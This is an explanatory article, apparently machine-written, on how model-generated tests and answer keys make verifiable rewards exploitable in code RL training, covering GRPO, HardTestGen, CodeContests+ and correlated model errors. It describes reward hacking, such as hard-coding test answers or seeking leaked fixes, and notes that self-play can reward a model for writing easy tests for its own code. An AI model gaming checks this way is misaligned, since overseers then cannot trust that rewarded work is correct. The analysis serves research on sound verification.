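# Tests and graders written by language models as a source of exploitable rewards

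## What a verifiable reward is and which parts of it models now write

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring each output with an automatic check. For example, a script compares the model's answer to a mathematics question with an answer key, or a set of tests runs a program the model wrote. Outputs that pass earn a reward, and training makes similar outputs more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, traces the term to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open model, and credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with popularizing the method. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied mostly on a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to predict which answer people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with the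 check, which takes little compute and needs no human annotator to score each output.

Developers also expected verifiable rewards to be hard to cheat. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based scoring of mathematics and programming answers as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This is true only to the extent that the checks are correct, and language models now write many of them.

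People write bad tests too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs that human reviewers had already screened. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Finding flaws in generated tests is therefore not enough to judge them. We also need to know how they compare with tests that people write, and what changes when there are hundreds of thousands of generated tests.

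### The training loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, such as a programming problem. The model being trained, called the policy, produces a group of different outputs for it. A verifier decides the reward, returning 1 for each output it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. It can be a test suite, a checking script or a judge model. The training program adjusts the policy's weights to make accepted outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, a single step covers 1,568 prompts with 16 outputs each, or about 25,000 outputs.

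The size of each adjustment commonly comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. A positive advantage raises the probability of the output and a negative one lowers it. Each output is compared only with other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used this formula with 64 outputs per question and a learned reward model, and it works the same way when the rewards are zeros and ones.

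Suppose the verifier accepts two outputs out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts only one of the eight, that output gets +2.65, so a rarer success has more influence on training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. When all eight outputs earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the developers of MiMo-V2.6 discard such groups.

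Trainers want hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that several asked for a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the grader accepts only one of 64 outputs, that output gets an advantage of about +7.9, so training reinforces it more strongly than it adjusts any other output in the group, even if the accepted output is wrong.

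The formula treats correct and incorrect outputs the same if the verifier accepts them. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how often this goes wrong for three small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Depending on the model, in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, none of the passing programs also passed a much larger set of extra tests. By that stricter standard, all the positive advantage in those groups went to wrong code.

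### Wrong outputs that pass and right ones that fail

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program sets its current maximum to 0, goes through the list, and replaces the maximum whenever it finds a larger number. Three tests run it on the lists [3, 1, 2], [10, 5] and [7]. It returns 3, 10 and 7, so it receives the full reward. It wrongly returns 0 for [−4, −2], but no test uses a list of only negative numbers.

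A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects, such as a sound repair that fails because a test insists on the exact wording of an error message. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematics answers reach a precision of at least 0.99 with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. These checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, but one that compares strings may not recognise "0.5" as "1/2". On general science questions, their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. Program tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code.

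Precision also depends on the policy. If a verifier accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted outputs are correct. If the policy is right 2% of the time, as on the hard tasks that trainers look for, the same verifier's precision is about 29%.

Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting the check or its surroundings instead of doing the task. A program that stores the three lists above and prints the matching answers would be a simple case. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive in which the agent seeks out leaked information, such as the repair published on the internet, while ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests.

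An environment is a training task together with its instruction, files, tools and verifier. Barber and Denain describe one in which an agent must use an imitation of the Airbnb website to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and a grader compares the agent's final answer with the correct one. A reference solution is one that the builders of a task take to be correct and use to compute expected outputs or to check that a test accepts correct solutions.

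### From hand-written tests to generated ones

The early test suites for model-written code were small and were used to evaluate models. HumanEval, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes it, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a hidden test suite. In 2023 the EvalPlus project used a language model and mutation (small automatic changes to existing inputs) to produce many more tests for the same problems. Its paper, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), reports that the new tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi, an 80-fold expansion of the tests lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, and about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions had errors. HumanEval had these flaws even though its problems were carefully made and few enough for one person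 to read in a few days.

On MBPP, automatically generated tests caught bugs that the hand-written tests had missed, but they also failed programs that were not wrong. Zhang counts an average of 3.1 original tests per task and 105.4 in the generated extension. Of the programs from an untrained model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the generated ones. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward during one model's training but failed the extra tests, and found that only 47.6% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as a generated test that rejected correct code, an input that the task did not allow, or a time limit.

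Training a model takes far more problems than measuring one. The datasets APPS and CodeContests gathered thousands of problems from contest sites. But *CodeContests+* (2025) explains that Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder do not publish their test cases, so a dataset can have a problem and many solutions to it but still lack a usable verifier. DeepSeek lacked these tests when it was preparing data for the stage before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company prompted an earlier model to write Python programs that print test inputs for 5,151 Codeforces and 2,504 AtCoder problems. The developers used correct human submissions to identify invalid tests, then selected tests that caught known wrong submissions.

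Tests for contest problems are easier to check, because they can be run on old submissions, both right and wrong. Even so, *CodeContests+* names incorrect test cases as a main cause of misjudged programs in CodeContests. A newly invented office task has no old submissions to check its tests against.

### The parts a model can write

A language model can write nearly every component of a training task, and each has its own way of going wrong.

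| Generated part | Mistake it can introduce | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Too few cases, or only easy ones | Wrong programs pass |
| Expected outputs | A wrong answer in the key | Correct programs fail, and programs with the same error pass |
| Input validator (a script that throws out illegal test inputs) | It admits illegal inputs or discards legal edge cases | Correct programs fail on inputs they never had to handle, or wrong ones escape the case that would expose them |
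| Output checker (a script for problems with several valid answers) | It recognises only one valid form, or skips a condition | Valid answers fail, or invalid ones pass |
| Rubric (a list of criteria for a judge model, a language model that scores the output) | It omits a requirement or adds one that nobody asked for | Incomplete work passes, or good work fails |
| Instruction | It leaves out behaviour that the tests require, or gives away the solution | Correct work fails, or copying earns the reward |
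| Files, databases and imitation software | Missing or contradictory data, or leftover traces of the solution | No correct output exists, or the policy can look the answer up |
| Reference solution | A bug | Every expected output computed from it contains the bug |

Current pipelines combine many of these. In the MiMo-V2.6 pipeline, a language model reconstructs the description of a software fault from the repair when the original lacks detail. Agents write tests for requests that employees contributed, and other agents produce the files, databases and local imitations of office software for professional tasks, along with the rubrics used to score them. Writing output checkers is a smaller job. *PaCoRe* (2026) reports that when a contest problem needs a checker, either a language model writes it or the problem is skipped.

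A pipeline that writes several parts of a task at once can repeat the same error in all of them. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), one generator produces the task specification, the executable verifier, the rubric and a hint. If the specification and the verifier contain the same error about what the task requires, comparing them won't reveal it. The pipeline also uses a judge model and an agent that inspects the environment before and after each attempt, which provides at least a second check.

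A generated environment can also make a task impossible. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in raw model-generated web environments were feasible, and that up to three rounds of automatic repair raised the share to 90.7%. An impossible task with a sound verifier mostly wastes computing time, because every attempt fails and the group of attempts gives no training signal. A verifier that accepts some wrong outputs does more harm, because any output that passes is a false positive and its group contains no correct output to compete with it.

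### How many tasks are in circulation

The published counts are large, but they don't form a single growth curve because they mix prompts, tasks and environments. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* listed 17,000 contest questions and 8,000 bug-fixing problems for reinforcement learning. By October, *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code model, listed 81,000 prompts in its programming set. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described 1,000 fully synthetic environments with an average of 35 tools each.

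Production rates may matter more than totals. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that writes computer-use tasks, each with its own Python script to judge the result, at roughly 35,000 candidates a day and about one dollar per accepted task. At ten minutes per task, about 730 people would need eight hours each to read one day's candidates. Of the generated judging scripts, 94.5% were executable, but this doesn't show whether their verdicts are right. Mistakes can also spread through reuse, because a fault in a shared environment image affects every task that depends on it. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to write and repair the configuration files that set up a task's software, and a separate project in which thousands of tasks share one environment image.

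The largest public collection among these is one that Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, announced in July 2026 in its post *Scaling Agentic RL*. It has about 365,000 tasks in 23 sets, with roughly 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in command-line work and 137,600 in web search. The company gathered them from other groups' datasets. Many of the software tasks come from changes that developers merged into real projects, and use the developers' own tests. Other tasks have parts that models generated, such as the roughly 13,800 command-line tasks that a chain of language models converted from StackOverflow questions.

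Prime Intellect's validation requires a software task's tests to pass with the reference repair and fail without any repair. R2E-Gym kept 4,522 of its 4,578 tasks, while Multi-SWE kept 2,232 of 4,703, after validation removed tasks that had broken images or unstable tests, or that counted as solved with no edits. SWE-rebench-V2 shrank from 32,079 tasks to 6,275, partly because broken images eliminated whole programming languages. Some of the 23 task sets had not yet been validated when the post appeared.

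Both checks are easy to pass because they run the verifier on only two outputs, the reference repair and the untouched project, while a policy in training will submit thousands of others. A test suite that accepts a half-finished repair can still pass both checks. So can one that rejects every sound repair except the original, because the reference repair passes its own tests by definition, a weakness that Prime Intellect itself points out.

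## Tests generated for programming-contest problems

Test suites generated for contest problems can be checked much more thoroughly than with Prime Intellect's two runs per suite. Researchers can run a suite on thousands of old submissions, or send new programs to a site such as Codeforces, and count how often the suite's result differs from the site's official verdict. Contest problems also specify which inputs are legal and how long a program may run, which few real software tasks do. Generated tests therefore probably have lower error rates on contest problems than on real software tasks.

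### A slow program that random tests miss

A contest program must be fast as well as correct, so one that gives every answer correctly but exceeds the time limit counts as wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a rooted tree to show how such a program can escape detection. Each edge has a length, and the task is to add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A simple program walks from each node up to the root, adding edge lengths on the way. For a tree with n nodes and depth d, this takes time proportional to n × d.

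Suppose the tree has 100,000 nodes and the test generator attached each new node to a random earlier one. The nodes are then about a dozen steps from the root on average, and the simple program finishes after roughly a million additions. In a chain, where every node except the last has exactly one child, the average walk is about 50,000 steps and the total is about 5 billion, so the program times out. Random generation practically never produces a long chain, so even a thousand more random trees would not expose the program unless whoever writes the generator thinks to include a chain.

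### How HardTestGen builds a suite

HardTestGen starts from a problem statement and a set of human-written solutions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes the test inputs and supporting scripts at an average cost of 23 cents per problem.

The model first writes the input validator. The prompt tells it to verify every "It's guaranteed that..." in the problem statement, but to skip constraints that would take too long to check. The model then receives the statement, a human solution and the validator, and produces inputs in several ways.

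The language model writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the samples in the problem statement. These can catch mistakes in logic, but the pipeline limits each to 300 characters, so they seldom catch a slow program. Because the model can't reliably write out 100,000 numbers, it produces larger inputs by writing a short function that prints a random legal input, which the pipeline runs 20 times.

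Random inputs are a poor test when a problem has only a few possible answers. If nearly every random input to a yes-or-no problem has the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" will pass. For these problems the model writes a separate generator for each answer, and the pipeline runs each of these ten times instead of using the general random generator.

The last kind of input targets mistakes the model expects in solutions. The model describes several faulty solutions, such as a brute-force search, works out when each would fail or time out, and writes an input generator for each situation. In an example from He and colleagues, the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up, given a row of up to 100,000 squares, each with a height. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a program that tries every starting square. On random heights, each walk ends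 after a step or two, so the program ran quickly and passed. It timed out when one of the targeted generators produced heights that descend across all 100,000 squares.

One test generator may catch by chance a bug that another misses. One Codeforces problem asks for the number of multiplications by 2 or 3 needed to turn a number n into a number m, or −1 if it can't be done. The generator that GPT-4o wrote for impossible cases always picks an m that is not a multiple of n. A program that divides m by n and removes all factors of 2 and 3, but doesn't check that nothing else is left, answers all those cases correctly, as well as the ten direct inputs. Another generator, meant to slow down brute-force searches, pairs a tiny n with a huge m. An input such as n = 1 and m = 450,000,001 exposes the mistake, because the program outputs 0 instead of −1.

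Once the validator has removed illegal inputs, the pipeline runs up to eight human solutions on the rest. If two agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs on which they agree and uses the shared answers as the expected outputs. This comparison is necessary because some supposed solutions are wrong. Many come from TACO, an earlier dataset with model-written test inputs, and have passed only TACO's own tests. For 25.4% of the problems, GPT-4o also writes an output checker.

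Agreement between accepted solutions is good evidence that an expected output is correct, but two solutions can share a bug. Discarding inputs on which they disagree can also remove useful tests, since such an input may be the difficult case that exposes a common mistake.

The pipeline produced usable suites for 26,600 of 32,500 problems. All the human solutions were faulty for 6.6% of the problems, no expected outputs survived the comparison for 5.9%, and the model produced no valid input for 3.7%. The 32,500 exclude problems without any human solution, for which a model would also have to supply the expected answers.

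### The generator and validator agents of CodeContests+

HardTestGen discards illegal inputs, while the system in ByteDance's *CodeContests+* sends them back to the model that wrote the generator, with an explanation of what was wrong.

A generator agent reads the statement, lists the constraints and considers which mistakes contestants are likely to make. It then writes a C++ program that takes command-line options, and about 20 commands that run the program with different options. For a problem about flower beds on a grid, the options can put the important squares in the corners, in a line, in a block or at random, and can set every bed to the smallest or largest number of flowers. Changing the random seed makes the same commands produce new tests. Running each command once gives 25 tests per problem on average, and running each five times gives 98. The reference solution supplies the expected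 outputs.

A validator agent uses the same statement to write a program that checks every input. When an input breaks a rule, the program reports the rule and, where possible, the line. The generator agent uses the report to revise its code, and the cycle repeats until all inputs pass.

The validator can also be wrong. The system runs it on the sample inputs in the statement, which are legal by definition, and sends the validator back for correction if it rejects any of them. This catches a validator that crashes or is too strict, but not one that overlooks a constraint, because that validator still accepts the samples. The developers say that they have no automatic remedy for overlooked constraints, so a small number of illegal tests remain.

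Another agent supplies the output checkers. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer. For these, the agent writes a custom checker. For the others, it picks a ready-made one, such as a checker that compares decimal numbers within a tolerance. The system then tests each checker on the sample output, which the checker must accept. According to *CodeContests+*, most of the faulty checkers reject correct answers.

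### Missing cases and invalid cases

Missing test cases produce false positives. The slow tree program, for example, passes because the suite has no chain-shaped tree. According to He and colleagues, 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. Of the programs that pass the original CodeContests tests, 46% give correct answers but are too slow for the official tests.

Invalid test cases mainly produce false negatives. Suppose the task is to put jobs in an order that respects their dependencies, and the problem statement rules out circular dependencies. If a test contains one anyway, no correct order exists, but whatever the reference solution prints becomes the expected output. A correct program that behaves differently on this input fails.

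Such tests were common in CodeContests, whose developers made most of them by mutation. When the ByteDance team ran its validators on the 1.18 million mutated tests, only 67.1% passed. People write incorrect tests too. *CodeContests+* mentions one in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest.

*CodeContests+* also attributes false positives to invalid cases, but the connection is indirect. A program has to pass every test, so adding an invalid one can't make a wrong program pass. An invalid case lets a wrong program through when it takes the place of a valid case that the program would have failed. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite effect on 1,000 problems with custom checkers. When they removed the remaining invalid inputs from CodeContests+, the share of wrong programs that the suite rejected fell slightly, from 82.18%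 to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had been failing only on invalid tests.

The remedies differ as well. A better validator removes invalid cases but doesn't add missing ones, such as a chain. More random seeds produce more cases of the same kinds, and if the generator sometimes breaks a rule, each extra test could reject a correct program.

### Precision against official verdicts

To measure precision and recall, He and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and GPT-4o each write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. To check the programs, they used an archive of official tests once published by the Japanese site AtCoder for its 653 problems, and submitted programs to Codeforces for the other 600. They also collected ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems, along with the site's verdicts. The table shows precision on the hardest problems, those at level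 4 or above on a seven-level scale.

| Test suite | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs written directly by a model | 7.97% | 47.29% | 42.82% |
| CodeContests | 10.81% | 57.66% | 56.80% |
| TACO | 17.83% | 63.31% | 62.23% |
| Direct inputs plus random or per-answer generators | 47.73% | 76.57% | 60.81% |
| Full HardTestGen suite | 55.88% | 82.37% | 64.16% |

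With direct inputs alone, about 92% of the 7B model's passing programs were wrong. Letting the model write generators, which can produce large inputs, brought the largest improvement on these problems. The targeted inputs added another eight percentage points of precision for the 7B model. On the easier level 2 problems, they raised precision from 53% to 95%.

The full suite also rejected few correct programs, with a recall of 95% for the 7B model and 96% for GPT-4o on the hardest problems. TACO's recall for GPT-4o was 75%, partly because TACO requires a program's output to match the expected text exactly. On a problem that asks for a quotient to within 0.001, it rejected a correct program for printing a different number of decimal places.

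The advantage is much smaller for programs by people. Across all difficulty levels, TACO's precision on human submissions was 81.5%, slightly above the full suite's 79.1%, although TACO rejected many more correct programs. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes that models and people make. The three models' wrong programs were too slow in 30.0% of cases, compared with only 14.9% for people's, and HardTestGen's large inputs are best at catching slow programs.

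The decimals make these percentages look more exact than they are. On Codeforces, the team submitted only 5% of the programs where the three suites being compared agreed, but half of those where they disagreed. The combined figures therefore give extra weight to programs on which at least one suite must be wrong. The figures for the 7B model on the hardest problems are probably also based on very few correct programs, since recall there is always 90%, 95% or 100% across the five suites. These problems can't explain the gap between 8% and 56%, but they may explain the gap between 48% and 56%.

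The official suites also lose less precision when tests are removed. When He et al. deleted 60% of the tests at random on 500 AtCoder problems, precision fell by 0.63% with the official tests and by 5.94% with the generated ones. They present this as a sign that their suite has little redundancy. It also means that fewer generated tests catch any given bug, so a single missing test is more likely to let a wrong solution pass.

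A stronger model writes better tests. On the same number of AtCoder problems, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, raised precision at level 4 from 84% to 93%. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, reached 77%. The same pipeline may therefore do better with current models than the table shows.

### Why precision depends on the policy

The same suite of direct inputs has a precision of 8% for one model and 47% for another. Most of the difference probably comes from how often each model is right.

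Let p be the share of the policy's programs that are correct, R the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and F the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The table shows the precision of a hypothetical suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, for policies that are right half, a tenth and a fiftieth of the time. To reach 90% precision with the weakest policy, the suite would have to accept only about 0.2% of wrong programs instead of 10%.

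| Share of programs that are correct | Correct programs accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong programs accepted, per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |

The policy also affects F. A model that often writes slow programs will have more incorrect programs pass a suite of small inputs than a model whose mistakes are mainly in logic. So precision measured with one model's programs may not hold for another model, or for the same model later in training.

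### Rates on labelled submissions

The ByteDance team reported R and F separately, using the true positive rate (another name for recall) and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects. F is 100% minus the true negative rate. Neither rate changes just because the pool contains more wrong programs.

For each problem, the team drew up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect contestant submissions from CodeContests. Running these 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems took more than 300 million program executions. On over 4,000 problems, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct submissions. The team traced this to invalid tests and the lack of checkers for problems with several answers. With five runs of each command, the new suites accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones on almost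 twice as many problems as the original tests. The team kept these problems as a separate set and used it for a training run.

*CodeContests+* gives the distribution of the rates across problems but not their averages, which two audits from early 2026 report. Shi and colleagues compared four suites on 2,000 problems, half of which need a custom checker. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, compared three of those suites on about 11 million submissions. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate.

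| Suite | Shi and colleagues, ordinary problems | Shi and colleagues, problems with a custom checker | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 98.96% / 76.33% | 84.73% / 77.69% | 85.18% / 81.52% |
| TACO | 96.46% / 83.70% | 82.67% / 85.48% | not measured |
| HardTests (made with HardTestGen) | 98.33% / 79.25% | 86.56% / 75.37% | 68.06% / 89.17% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% / 85.72% | 96.62% / 84.04% | 83.84% / 89.35% |

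By these figures, CodeContests+ accepts between a tenth and a sixth of wrong submissions, fewer than the original CodeContests in every column. The figure from Cai and colleagues is for the version with about 97 tests per problem. When they increased the number of tests per problem from 25 to 97, the true negative rate rose from 86.0% to 89.4%, but the true positive rate fell from 85.7% to 83.8%.

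The two audits got different results for HardTests. One found that the suite accepts about a fifth of wrong programs and nearly all correct ones on ordinary problems. The other found that it accepts only a ninth of wrong programs but rejects almost a third of correct ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests may reject valid solutions because it concentrates on edge cases. Differences in how the audits were set up may matter as much. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from every suite before scoring it, replaced weak checkers with their own and used the same compilers as Codeforces. About 2.7% of the HardTests cases failed their validator. With an average of 39 tests per problem, that is about one invalid test each, which is enough to reject a correct program.

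Shi and colleagues found that HardTests accepts more wrong programs than TACO. This need not contradict the precision table, because they scored contestants' submissions, and HardTestGen had no overall advantage in precision on human-written programs. HardTestGen's strength is with slow programs written by models, which neither audit measured.

Both audits also present improved test suites. Cai and colleagues ran a generated suite on submissions known to be correct or incorrect, then had GPT-5 revise the generator to fix cases where the suite's verdicts disagreed with the known labels. After three rounds, the suite reached a true positive rate of 89.4% and a true negative rate of 90.9% with only 40 tests per problem. Shi and colleagues had an agent read wrong submissions that the old tests accepted and write an input to break each one. Adding these inputs to CodeContests+ raised the true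 negative rate on ordinary problems from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the true positive rate fell from 96.0% to 95.9%.

The improved suites probably score better in these results than they would on new programs. Cai and colleagues tested their suite on a pool that includes the submissions they had used to revise it. Shi and colleagues wrote their inputs to break particular submissions in the dataset, so much of the gain may come from catching those same submissions. Their best attacking model, DeepSeek V3.2, found a breaking input for 65% of the known wrong programs it targeted.

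Even if the rates held for new programs, many false positives would remain on a hard task. If a policy is right half the time, the change that Shi and colleagues measured on ordinary problems would raise precision, the share of rewarded programs that are correct, from about 87% to 96%. If the policy is right 2% of the time, precision would rise from about 12% to 35%, so nearly two thirds of the rewarded programs would still be wrong. These figures assume that the policy makes the same kinds of mistakes as the human contestants. It may not, since slow programs made up a higher share of the models' errors.

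## Tests whose expected answers also come from a model

A test consists of an input and an expected answer. HardTestGen and the other contest pipelines get their expected answers from programs that people wrote, but nobody has written a program to solve a problem that a language model has just invented. Software engineers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

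Test inputs are easier for a model to write than expected answers. A model can write a generator for large inputs, but it can't work out the answers just by reading the inputs. That takes a correct program, which is what the policy is supposed to learn to write. Small models also get many short answers wrong. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of model-written tests on a benchmark of real-world functions at 18.3% for an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters and 27.7% for one with 7 billion.

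### Agreement as a substitute

Without a trusted solution, a pipeline can look for agreement between generated programs and tests. CodeT, a 2023 method, used this agreement to choose among a model's answers. It samples many programs and tests from one model, runs every program on every test, and groups the programs that pass the same tests. A group's score is the number of its programs times the number of tests they pass. Six programs that pass the same ten tests score 60, and two programs that pass the same twelve tests score 24, so CodeT prefers the group of six.

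Later projects used agreement to build training data. In AceCoder, a model writes tests from the problem statement, and the pipeline discards any test that a stronger model's solution fails. This is a reference check in which a model also writes the reference solution. For rStar-Coder, a model writes the inputs, and the expected output is the one that most of the model's sampled solutions produce. In KodCode, models write both the solution and the tests, and the pipeline keeps a problem if the solution passes. Like HardTestGen's comparison of human solutions, these filters can't catch a mistake shared by the outputs they compare.

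### Why agreement might show correctness

The filters rest on three assumptions: each solver is more likely to be right than wrong, solvers that are wrong give different wrong answers, and one solver's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all three hold, agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. For example, if five solvers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, and all five are wrong on only about one in 3,000 problems.

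Accurate expected answers are hard to guarantee on the problems that trainers want most. If the policy solves a problem only a few percent of the time, the solvers that supply the expected answers have to be much stronger than the policy. Wrong answers usually differ when the output is something like a 12-digit number, because two unrelated bugs seldom print the same one, but on a yes-or-no problem every wrong program prints the same answer.

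Independence determines how much extra solvers or tests help. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, state this premise openly in a proof about choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. If at least one of N candidate programs is correct and K tests are independent, then

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

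Here α is the share of tests with a wrong expected answer. For each wrong program, some share of the tests have a correct expected answer and make that program fail. δ is the lowest of these shares, and the proof requires it to be larger than α. With 16 candidates, α at 10% and δ at 30%, bringing the bound below 5% takes 286 tests. Because tests from one model may depend on each other, the proof's appendix suggests replacing K with a smaller, effective number of tests.

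### A misreading that becomes the answer key

Suppose a problem describes a fictional calendar in which every fourth year is a leap year, without exceptions, and asks for a program that determines whether a given year is a leap year. In the real calendar, century years that are not divisible by 400, such as 1900, are not leap years. Seven of ten sampled solutions apply the real-world rule, and three follow the problem statement.

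| Input | Correct answer | Seven solutions | Three solutions | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | yes | no | yes | **no** |

The majority makes "no" the expected answer for 1900, so correct programs fail. If five of the eight programs in a training group use the familiar rule, the GRPO formula gives each of them an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three correct programs −1.29, which trains the policy to ignore the statement.

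If the pipeline instead keeps only inputs on which all ten solutions agree, it drops 1900, and programs using either rule pass the remaining tests. CodeT's scoring also fails to select the correct rule. If the model writes both versions of the 1900 test along with the other three tests, each group of programs passes four of the five, so the familiar rule scores 28 and the correct one 12.

If each solver had an independent 30% chance of making this mistake, seven or more out of ten would make it on about 1% of such problems. If instead the wording had a 30% chance of misleading every solver and otherwise misled none, each solver would be just as accurate, but all ten would agree on the wrong answer 30% of the time.

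### Nine judges, about two votes

Different models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

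Using better models doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may account for some of this, since good models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

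Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

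$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, adding judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with roughly 94% for independent judges of the same individual accuracy. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. A pipeline that accepts an expected answer because every model agrees on it relies on this kind of unanimity.

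Kohli tried several remedies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and lowered the count to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave a count of 1.93. Except for one method that gave unstable results, statistical methods that weight the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of language questions, but Kohli estimated this from pooled labels, which don't show the habits of individual annotators.

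*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar limit in labelling products for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more evidence than a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a vote can be useful even when it carries much less evidence than its size suggests.

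None of these experiments measured the expected outputs of programs. A program can print many more different wrong outputs than a model choosing among three labels, so agreement on a long numerical answer is better evidence against accidental bugs than Kohli's figures imply. It is much weaker evidence against a shared misreading, because programs that correctly implement the same wrong rule print the same output, however long. If the errors of the 286 tests in the earlier calculation were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the tests would count for about 2.5 independent ones.

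### When one model writes the code and the tests

In self-play, one model writes both programs and tests and learns from running them against each other. The tests can get harder as the programs improve, but the model can also earn reward by writing easy tests.

Suppose a program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes. A test suite earns half a point if all its tests are valid, and up to another half point for making the program fail. If the program fails every test in a valid suite, the suite earns 1 point and the program earns 0. If the tests are valid but so easy that the program passes them all, the suite earns 0.5 and the program earns 1. A model that receives both rewards therefore gets 1.5 points from the easy tests and 1 point from the hard ones. In practice, GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt with each other instead of adding up the two rewards, so the incentive depends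 on how the developers set up the training.

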